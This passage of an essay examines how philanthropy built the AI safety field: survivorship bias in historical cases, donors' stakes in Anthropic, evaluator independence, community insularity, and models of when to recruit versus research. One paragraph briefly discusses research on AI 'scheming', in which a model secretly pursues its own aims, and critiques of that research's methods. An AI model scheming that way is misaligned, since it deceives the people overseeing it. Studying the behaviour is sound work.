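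Muehlhauser thinks the advocates may have made things worse for themselves. They appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, whose help they needed. Chemists resented the attention Drexler's ideas received and wrongly suspected that a lot of funding had come with it. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, had similar trouble with biologists who study the effects of cold. By one cryonicist's account, these biologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

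A simpler explanation is that the machines may not be possible and the frozen people may not be revivable. Muehlhauser admits that this could account for everything. AI safety also fits his theory poorly. Yudkowsky wrote for the public for years before his institute did much technical research, and the field still grew, perhaps because AI systems became impressive in the meantime.

### Why these cases are misleading

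Muehlhauser looked mainly for well-documented cases that resembled research on AI risk in mid-2016. Good sources are much easier to find for a field that flourished than for one that disappeared after a few conferences. Suppose donors tried to build 100 fields with the same fellowships and workshops, and ten thrived. If historians wrote about all ten successes but only two of the failures, the methods would seem to have worked in 83 per cent of cases instead of 10 per cent.

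In Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Holden Karnofsky reviewed a casebook of foundations' achievements. Many of the foundations had picked an important and neglected problem, but few had a strategy that seemed especially clever or crucial. He suspected that the choice of problem matters most. He may well be right, but a book of successes can't show it, because the foundations that failed may have picked equally good problems.

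Donors also select. Weaver looked for sciences that had already had some success and obviously had more to come. A donor who is good at spotting fields that are about to grow will have an impressive record even if his money makes little difference. In most of the cases that Muehlhauser studied, something else was also pushing the field forward:

| Field | Private money | Sign of growth | What else was pushing it |
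|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million, 1985–89 | 40% of federal judges had attended a seminar by 1990 | Easy discoveries, and ideas that suited business |
| Bioethics | About $10–20 million, late 1960s and 1970s | No medical school surveyed required an ethics course in 1972, and 84% did in 1984 | Heart transplants, research scandals and doctors' lack of interest |
| Geriatrics | $451 million from one foundation by 2012 | Questions on medical licensing exams | An ageing population |
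| Environmentalism | Foundation money to start many groups, then mostly small donors | Sierra Club membership rose from 16,500 to 246,000 between 1960 and 1985 | Sudden public alarm about pollution |

Muehlhauser thinks bioethics and geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without their donors, though he is less sure about bioethics. Even if he is right about both, a field's size is weak evidence of whether the money did any good. American bioethicists, for example, took over a subject that doctors had neglected and shaped how later doctors were taught to think about it, but people still disagree about whether this was an improvement.

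In existential-risk work, a field's growth is even weaker evidence that it has achieved its purpose. Donors could count the judges trained in law and economics and the cases conservative lawyers won, but they can't count the wars that nuclear experts prevented. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, and nobody knows how much of that is due to arms control, deterrence or luck.

### Which lessons survive?

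The most common lesson is that donors need to be patient. Weaver's programme lasted 18 years, and Olin supported law and economics for more than two decades. Open Philanthropy describes a donor who backed a new think tank for 16 years, while similar groups without such funding had to chase short contracts and ended up working like consulting firms. But donors were patient with cryonics and molecular nanotechnology too. The evidence suggests that fields usually need long support, but not that long support is enough.

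There is better evidence that the people a donor trains need careers outside the donor's own institutions. Weaver's scientists worked in universities that paid many of their costs, and Olin's fellows became law professors. The John A. Hartford Foundation, which supplied the $451 million for geriatrics, worked with its grantees to get questions about old age into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. In each case, someone other than the donor came to want the people the donor had trained. Weaver thought biophysics lacked this outside demand, though he never tested whether money could have created it.

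The case for having several funders rests mostly on common sense, though MacArthur's exit is a warning against relying too heavily on one. But one foundation did a great deal for geriatrics, and the small group of donors behind the conservative legal movement could change course together after the Horowitz report. Environmental groups, which had thousands of small supporters, had no comparable strategy. Several large donors who talk to each other may be the best compromise, but none of these histories shows whether that works better than the alternatives.

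Teles recommends brutal honesty about failure, and the Horowitz report is a good example. But it is only one case, and plenty of movements have presumably commissioned harsh reports and carried on as before. Teles also found that the change came from new organisations, while the old ones adapted late or not at all. This is a reason for donors to keep some money for groups that don't exist yet.

Teles's other advice is harder to apply. Conservative donors relied on their own judgement of the people they funded, and he thinks this can work better than precise measurement when the goal is as vague as changing the climate of opinion. He may be right about that goal, but donors who favour a grantee have a motive to believe him, and the outcomes of AI safety training programmes are easy enough to check.

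Muehlhauser also draws a caution from neoliberalism, the free-market movement that Hayek helped lead. Its donors were patient and strategic, but its policies also favoured large companies and their owners, who could afford to promote them. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing human extinction haven't been born, so they can't fund the work. Environmentalism grew without rich beneficiaries, but mainly because millions of living people were worried about their air and water.

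## Do donors' interests and a close community bias the work?

Several of the largest donors to work on AI risk have owned shares in AI companies, and many of the people they fund are each other's friends, former colleagues or spouses. Some critics say that donors' financial interests affect what gets funded. Others say that a close community narrows what its members believe, or that a few private individuals have too much influence over questions in which everyone should have a say. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a donor who owns no shares in AI companies may still fund only his friends' ideas, and may have too much influence even if his judgement is excellent.

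Having a motive for bias is also different from being biased. A referee whose brother plays for the home side has a motive to favour it, but showing that he did means looking at his decisions. Most of the evidence about donors concerns motives for bias rather than the work itself.

### Donors with a stake in the companies

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's staff expected influencing OpenAI's approach to safety to do more good than the money. They disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The grant bought no shares, so the conflict of interest was personal rather than financial. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and had joined Anthropic by early 2025, according to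 Fortune (2025).

In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. FTX bought about $500 million of shares the following year. The money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund therefore came from people or companies with a stake in the same AI developer. Tallinn has argued that investors who care about safety can displace investors who don't, but he has also worried that such investments help the technology to spread.

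Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*, according to the AP report on KSL. The spokesperson didn't name the non-profit. *Forbes* has put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At the November 2026 offer price, it would be worth up to $12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

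The transfer deals with the suspicion that the couple want to get richer, but a charity can have financial interests too. If the stake is near the upper limit, a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the non-profit $1.2 billion, about as much as Coefficient planned to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026. Even people who sincerely want to give that money away would have a reason to hope Anthropic does well.

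The same problem affects the bodies that check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models. The new version recommends that large AI companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to such reviewers, according to Transformer. A non-profit that depends on these donations would lose income if Anthropic's share price fell, even though it owns no shares in the company.

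In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, of a conflict of interest. He claimed that METR evaluates Anthropic while receiving support from Good Ventures and Coefficient, which are partly funded by Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in "our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

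Even if all of this is true, METR may still have a conflict of interest. It also depends on the companies for free use of the models it tests, and a company that disliked a report could make the next test harder. A list of METR's donors would not show this dependence. Bass finds METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously favourable, but a favourable review is evidence of bias only if the model deserved a worse one.

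### Has the money followed the shares?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

A rejection is very weak evidence of bias. Suppose an unbiased funder turns down nine applicants in ten, while a biased one would always turn down a group like Elmore's. Someone who thought bias 50 per cent likely before hearing of the rejection should think it 53 per cent likely afterwards. If five such groups applied and the funder rejected them all, the figure would rise to 63 per cent.

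Another, more innocent explanation is that a funder who wants to persuade companies and legislators may think protests put them off. Even if this belief is mistaken, it isn't corrupt, but it would also be convenient for a shareholder. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down, and critics call this motivated reasoning. He could be right about what companies will accept, but he could also be slower to notice if he were wrong.

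Some of the evidence counts against the accusation. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI safety before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain why it cares about the subject. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's charge. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet the fund that distributes much of his money in 2025 recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants governments to stop the kind of work Anthropic does.

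Owning shares could still affect which remedies a donor prefers. Coefficient could test this by checking whether the proportion of its AI money going to groups that seek to slow the companies down changed after Moskovitz invested in 2021. It would have to count rejected applications as well as grants, because there may have been few such groups to fund before 2021. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

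### Did the field help to create the companies it worries about?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who worked on existential risk for about a decade before becoming one of the field's harshest critics, thinks DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of that field. In a discussion led by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that all three companies came from a group of overlapping movements that includes effective altruism and transhumanism. Torres thinks that without these movements, almost nobody would be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

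The existential-risk community has historical links to AI companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Institute's yearly Summit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours has listed jobs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so field-building has also helped to staff them.

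But Torres's conclusion is too strong. Academics developed neural networks over decades, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors, so a university could in theory have built the first GPT. Someone would probably have built such models without Yudkowsky, but perhaps later.

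Even a short delay would have been valuable. If the early field brought dangerous AI forward by two years, the roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025 lost two years of preparation. That is 2,200 person-years of research, or five and a half years' work by the field at its estimated size in 2022. Defenders can reply that the leading companies would have cared less about safety if other people had founded them. Neither effect can be measured, but the early field's links to these companies are much better documented than any distortion of grants. Those links also required no financial conflict of interest, since people who sincerely feared a technology persuaded others that it was worth building.

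### How the community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a centre for research on technology policy, studied how people in AI safety come to believe what they do. First Monday published their paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", in its 2024 special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field, and Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of Overthink that they started by looking at what the Future Fund had paid for.

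The paper is a qualitative analysis of four places where the community produces and spreads ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers on AI safety, and competitions that offer prizes for solving problems or making good arguments. On the forums, people publish research without peer review and others quickly build on it. For career advice, 80,000 Hours tells readers which problems are important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs working on them.

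Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company and spends her spare time reading forum papers on making language models safer. She may never have to defend her views to anyone who doesn't share the community's assumptions. Her colleagues' agreement will look like independent support, although many of them read the same book at the same age.

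This is a plausible account of how a mistake could spread, but it doesn't identify an actual mistake. The paper deliberately doesn't examine other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, macroeconomics, which also has favourite textbooks, seminars, forecasts and prizes. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, which is evidence that they aren't cynical but not that they are right.

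Prizes can also reward dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. All six winners gave reasons to expect less danger or slower progress than many in the field feared. One of the top prizes went to three economists who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The choice of winners suggests that Open Philanthropy was willing to hear views other than its own. But it also chose the question and the judges, and it could reward objections without acting on them.

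### How separate are safety and ethics research?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Many of them think talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these harms. People in AI safety often reply that ethics researchers' demands are too vague for an engineer to carry out.

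Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

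The 83 per cent figure is less striking than it first looks, because it appears to leave out the 51 per cent of people in the network whose papers used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field, and the three figures fit together exactly if the calculation excludes those people. Among the remaining specialists, choosing partners at random would keep about half of all collaborations within a field, so 83 per cent still indicates a large gap.

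Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people link the groups. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any science write with many others. Their better evidence is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

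These findings don't measure the community Ahmed studied. Most of what the conferences count as safety research has no particular connection with effective altruism, and the study excludes forum posts and unreviewed papers, where the most insular work would be. The study shows that two specialisms have grown apart, as specialisms often do, but not that either has reached false conclusions as a result.

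### What a tight community gains and loses

The Transformer article on insularity gives examples of what such a community can miss. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for the subject misguided and blames the leaders of Anthropic and like-minded grantmakers. If he is right, donors' tastes have changed what young researchers study. But he is describing his opponents in a dispute about research strategy, and donors may have funded the subject because researchers were already interested in it.

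In 2025 a group that included scientists at the British government's AI Security Institute argued that research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own, risked repeating a mistake from attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1970s researchers who were fond of their chimpanzees took strings of signs for sentences, until stricter analysis showed that the animals were mostly copying their trainers. Most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous. The critics took the danger seriously but wanted better experimental controls and more careful language. Their criticism is useful because anyone can check it against a particular experiment.

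Insularity also has benefits, especially for a young field. Most academics used to dismiss AI alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. If its first researchers had needed the approval of ordinary reviewers and hiring committees, many would probably have worked on something else. People who trust each other can also share results in days, while even the fastest conferences take about three months. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Choosing people this way saves him work but puts strangers at a disadvantage.

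These advantages shrink as the field grows. In 2005, if a small circle of friends didn't do the research, often nobody did, but today there are reviewers, students and whole university groups outside that circle. A reader commenting on the Transformer article thought it ignored how much had changed. He wrote that most MATS participants now publish at a main conference, and that forecasters who expect AI to transform the world soon have worked closely with others who think it will be a normal technology. He may overestimate how much such contacts achieve, but the community is at least partly open now.

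### Who gave them the right to decide?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. It combined transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) with strong longtermism and the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Few people hold all these views. Yet on Bostrom's definition, a peaceful civilisation that never reached technological maturity would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study what could cause human extinction separately from how bad it would be, and they called for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

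Their strongest argument is that people who share mistaken values do not see them as mistaken. Better data would not correct the mistake, though outsiders might if insiders had some reason to listen to them.

One reply to the charge that existential-risk work is itself undemocratic is that almost everyone objects to being killed by a virus or a machine, whether or not they accept longtermism. Another is that democracies have trouble with existential risk, because future people can't vote and the public rarely demands preparation for a disaster that has never happened. These are good replies, but they don't settle who should choose between remedies that favour different people, such as strict controls on AI and a faster search for medical treatments.

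Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that both authors had lost sleep, friends and collaborators because of the paper. Some colleagues had feared that donors would stop funding them or their institutes. This is good evidence that researchers were afraid of their funders, but not that the funders would have punished them. Both authors worked at institutes that the same circle of donors supported, and the following year effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. But even groundless fear can bias a field by stopping people from writing some papers, and a list of grants would not show this.

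The donors' influence now reaches well beyond research. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center first housed METR, became head of safety at the American government's centre for AI standards, and his wife advises Coefficient on AI.

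Other groups also pay to be heard in Washington. Meta alone spends more than $20 million a year on lobbying, and scientific societies have long paid for fellows in Congress. Ethics researchers took part in the Senate forum where Chuck Schumer asked participants for their probability of doom. It would be strange to forbid only the people worried about extinction from making their case. But a congressional office may not think of a free adviser as a lobbyist, and it should at least know who pays her.

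Philanthropy also costs the public money, which strengthens the public's claim to a say in it. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Elon Musk's plan to give every American child a SpaceX share would be worth about $10 billion, and that he could save about $7 billion in tax by using a charity. On those figures, other taxpayers would bear most of the cost of a gift that Musk alone had designed.

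### What would make the work more independent?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A philosopher asked Ahmed whether AI safety had a custom of declaring funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry now have to. Ahmed answered that she and her colleagues had seen the opposite: forum users advised each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit could set a better example by disclosing its name, the size of its stake and who decides when to sell, so that readers could judge its grants. Disclosure does not remove a conflict, though, and people may stop reading a page of declared marriages and shareholdings.

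Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict. Once the restrictions on early shareholders lift, the non-profit could sell and put the money into a broad fund. It would miss some gains if Anthropic prospered, but it would be less likely to run short of money when an AI company's failure made safety work most urgent.

Eleven months before FTX collapsed, Cremer's forum post called for breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers, funding critical research and making funding decisions more open. Having several funders would help an applicant whom one of them disliked, but it would offer less protection against a financial interest they all shared. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that most of the new AI money will pass through Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives,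 and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Even if the field had ten funders, all of them could have less money if AI companies did badly.

Outside checking of research is rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not compare them with other AI papers, which may cite outside checks just as rarely. He proposes a code of practice that would require independent verification of safety claims. Its four levels of disclosure would let researchers show dangerous details or trade secrets to a reviewer without making them public.

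Someone has to pay such reviewers, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the arrangement matters. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported what happened when some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors drew a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers could show bias because they could compare the auditors' figures with the true ones.

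AI companies and their staff could pay into a similar pool. People who hold no AI shares would run it and assign evaluators to each company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. That access would be very useful, but it doesn't determine who picks the evaluators, who can dismiss them or whose donations pay their salaries. A pool could settle all three for company reviews, but it would do less for basic research, where nobody yet knows the right answer and a second measurement can't expose a biased one.

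## When should effort go into capacity, and when into research?

Whether donors should fund more researchers or more research depends heavily on how much time is left. New recruits take years to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding and training them, but research that starts too early may address the wrong problem.

### Ord's case for building first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He thinks people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have had a better idea of what to do.

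Other kinds of work are worth more early on. One is what Ord calls course setting, because a movement wastes less effort if it discovers early that it is going the wrong way. Another is self-improvement, since a degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Growth may matter most. Money invested in shares might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but a movement can grow much faster than that until it has reached most of the people who are easy to interest. Ord warned that very fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

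Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. That would take growth of 20 per cent a year for 25 years, or 14 per cent a year for 35 years. A very small movement might manage this, but Ord expected growth to level off.

Research also needs an early start if it has many stages that must be done in order. Ord calls this serial depth, and it was the consideration he felt least sure about. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

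Ord also gave rough estimates. He found it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of research in 2014. He gave no data for either figure and thought that quantitative models might help.

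Ord's advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended putting more effort into growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and more into specific risks after that. He also favoured building up money and political influence early, for much the same reason that Bostrom favoured a flexible support base.

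Ord made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, make the subject respectable to other academics, or give donors and recruits something concrete to support. Most of what the Future of Humanity Institute published would fit at least one of these exceptions, so it is hard to say which early research his advice rules out.

### A simple model

The effect of time is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *N* people spend the first *s* years recruiting. Everyone they recruit also recruits, so the group grows at a rate *g*. Then they all switch to research until year *T*, when the danger arrives. The research they do, in worker-years, is:

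*N* × e^(*gs*) × (*T* − *s*)

Delaying the switch from building capacity to doing research lets the workforce grow at the rate *g*, but the time left for research, *T* − *s*, shrinks at the rate 1/(*T* − *s*). The two rates are equal when 1/*g* years remain, so the best time to switch is *s* = *T* − 1/*g*.

If 100 people start and *g* is 0.3, they should recruit until 3.3 years remain, then switch to research. With 20 years available, they would recruit for 16.7 years and then do about 49,500 worker-years of research, compared with 2,000 if they never recruited. With five years, they would recruit for 1.7 years and do 550 worker-years instead of 500. With less than 3.3 years, any recruiting would reduce the amount of research they do.

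A growth rate of 0.3 is not outlandish, since rough headcounts of the AI safety field for 2022 and 2025 imply 0.34. But the 20-year plan ends with 14,800 people, more than 13 times as many people as the whole field had in 2025.

### What the simple model leaves out

Growth slows when a group runs out of people to persuade. Suppose that only 1,000 people would ever join, and that the growth rate falls steadily as the group approaches that number. With 20 years available, the group should switch from recruiting to research after about 9.8 years, when it has about 670 members. It would do about 6,900 worker-years of research, which is a seventh of the original figure but more than three times what it could do without recruiting.

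Recruits may also be less able than the founders. If each does half as much research, the 20-year total falls by about half, and recruiting increases total research only if at least 6.7 years remain. The same is true if twice as many researchers achieve only 1.4 times as much, because they get in each other's way or pursue the best ideas first.

Some recruits would have joined anyway, as with the training programmes. If three-quarters would have, recruiting adds people at a net rate of only 0.075 and is worthwhile only if more than 13 years remain.

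| Assumption | Shortest time in which recruiting pays |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3 years |
| Recruits do half as much research as founders | 6.7 years |
| Twice as many researchers achieve 1.4 times as much | 6.7 years |
| Twice as many researchers achieve 1.23 times as much | 11.1 years |
| Three-quarters of recruits would have joined anyway | 13.3 years |

With 20 years left, recruiting wins in every row. With five years left, it wins only in the first.

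Some research has to be done in successive stages, which also limits how long a group can keep building capacity. If a problem needs eight years of such stages and the group has 20 years, it has to switch to research by year 12, however fast it is growing. It would then do about 29,300 worker-years of research. Switching later could raise that to 49,500, but would leave too little time to finish. If only five years remained, nobody could solve the problem, and the group should work on something else.

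### Two published models

Cotton-Barratt wrote the first careful comparison of movement growth and direct work, *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). It was a working paper for the Global Priorities Project, a group within the Centre for Effective Altruism. He described people by how much they know about a movement and how favourably they regard it. He concluded that a young movement should choose its activities partly by their effect on growth, while a fairly mature one should usually do direct work. He also advised young movements to avoid needless controversy, because a bad reputation can limit their eventual size.

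The paper took him a week or two, and one commenter quotes him as saying that his estimates were "basically pulled out of my head". In 2017 he added that larger groups spend more of their time coordinating, a point he had left out. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a group of 20 contains 190. He thought the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

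*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a single funder should spend its money. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI development, and saving. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts raise it a little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones a little again.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year, should spend between 5 and 35 per cent. If the median forecast for AGI was 2030, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 25 per cent if safety was easy and 35 per cent if it was hard. If the median was 2050, the best rate was 15 per cent if safety was easy and about 5 or 6 per cent if it was hard. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better to save until it has enough money for extra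 spending to make a large difference. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which uses a coarser model in which donors set their spending once a decade, also supports faster spending when AI is near.

Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers as part of the stock of research, and they count community-building as a possible form of influence, so this is not quite a comparison of capacity and research. The result also depends on about 40 inputs that Cook guessed. He wrote that he had thought about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only that long.

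One of those guesses, that effective altruists had $32.3 billion, soon proved wrong. The estimate, which Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days later. In their model, halving the money available for AI safety lowers the funder's score, a discounted chance of success, from 0.317 to 0.219. The advice to spend faster than 3 per cent is more robust than the exact rates, since it held when they assumed that money would grow more slowly.

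In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder that had planned for medium timelines and learnt that they were short could raise its score by 40 per cent by changing its spending, while one that had made the opposite mistake could gain 20 per cent. On these figures, expecting AI too late is worse than expecting it too early.

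### What if nobody knows the deadline?

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a movement that can either grow or use its people and money for direct work. In all their results, the movement starts its greatest effort only after the most likely date for AGI. One EA Forum reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

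The simple model of recruiting shows how such a result can arise. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be five or 20 years away, and the same 100 people must choose a plan before they know which.

| Plan | Worker-years if the deadline is in 5 years | Worker-years if it is in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research from the start | 500 | 2,000 |
| Recruit for 1.7 years, then research | 550 | 3,000 |
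| Half recruit and half research throughout | 370 | 6,400 |
| Recruit for 16.7 years, then research | 0 | 49,500 |

The last plan has by far the highest average, although it leaves an even chance that nobody will have done any research when the danger arrives. Its average is so high because fast growth makes the long future productive enough to outweigh everything else. This result is suspect, mainly because it assumes that growth continues for so long and counts every worker-year equally. The first few hundred worker-years on a problem are probably worth much more than the last few hundred.

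Splitting the group in half looks much more sensible. Over five years, the group would do about three-quarters as much research as it could without recruiting, and over 20 years, more than three times as much. With some warning, it could do better than the table shows, because the recruiters could switch to research for the last few years.

### The meta trap

Every plan that begins with recruiting depends on recruiters eventually doing something else. Effective altruists call recruitment and similar work "meta", and they call the danger that it never leads to anything else the "meta trap". Shah's *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) added several such dangers to those Peter Hurford had described the year before.

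People who have spent ten years recruiting may not be good at research, and their jobs and friendships will depend on recruiting, so only some of them may switch when the time comes. With 20 years available, the recruiting plan still beats immediate research if just over 4 per cent switch. With ten years it needs 41 per cent, and with five years 91 per cent. A young movement with decades ahead of it can therefore do better by recruiting even if most of its people never do any direct work, but one that expects AI within five years needs almost all of them to switch.

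Hurford also worried about long chains of indirect work. A donor might pay someone to find mentors for student groups, whose members would recruit other students, some of whom would later do useful work. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 33 per cent chance. To match direct work that was sure to succeed, it would have to do about three times as much good if it worked. Hurford responded by dividing his donations equally between indirect and direct work.

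There is little evidence that work on existential risk has fallen into the trap. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants in 2025 were only about 15 per cent of what it expected to spend on AI and biosecurity the following year. MIRI spent years mainly on recruiting and then moved to research within months. Shah himself said, five years after his post, that its biggest weakness was not showing that anyone had fallen into any of these traps.

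A better objection to recruiting is that good research also brings people in. Forethought's *Donate* page says that good ideas in AI safety won out surprisingly quickly, and that its own research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, to found an AI safety investment fund. Forethought was asking for donations, but Cotton-Barratt, writing about growth, also thought that direct work could be one of the best ways to build a promising field with no track record, because it shows newcomers that progress is possible.

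If researchers attract newcomers half as fast as full-time recruiters do, full-time recruiting is worthwhile only if at least 4.6 years remain, instead of 3.3. If researchers attract people just as fast, nobody should recruit full-time. The 2023 survey of people in the field suggests that recruiters have an advantage, since many more people named a university group as an important influence than named Bostrom's writing. But the groups needed material to discuss, which was often writing like Bostrom's.

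### Should donors give before the Anthropic money arrives?

Donors also have to consider what other donors will soon do. Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that money would achieve much more before Anthropic's employees could sell their shares than afterwards. He normally gave away half his income and was considering using his savings to give more.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He can give it all now or half in each year. The $100,000 he might hold back would increase the charity's money by 9 per cent this year but by only 1 per cent next year. If every doubling of the charity's income does the same amount of good, that $100,000 is worth nearly nine times as much now. Investing it for the year would hardly help, because at 7 per cent it would grow to only $107,000.

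The $10 million might never arrive. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, and that employees might wait years to sell their shares or might want to fund other things. If the charity would otherwise receive another $1 million next year, then, ignoring interest, giving everything now is still better as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10 per cent. Some charities would face worse odds. For example, a donor who supports a group that wants to stop AI development can't assume that Anthropic's staff will take over the funding.

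Kaufman's argument applies to both research and capacity, but is especially strong for work that prepares an organisation to use more money. He had learnt from running a programme to detect new pathogens that expansion takes time. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. Transformer reports that his post started a wider discussion, in which Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged charities to prepare for more press attention.

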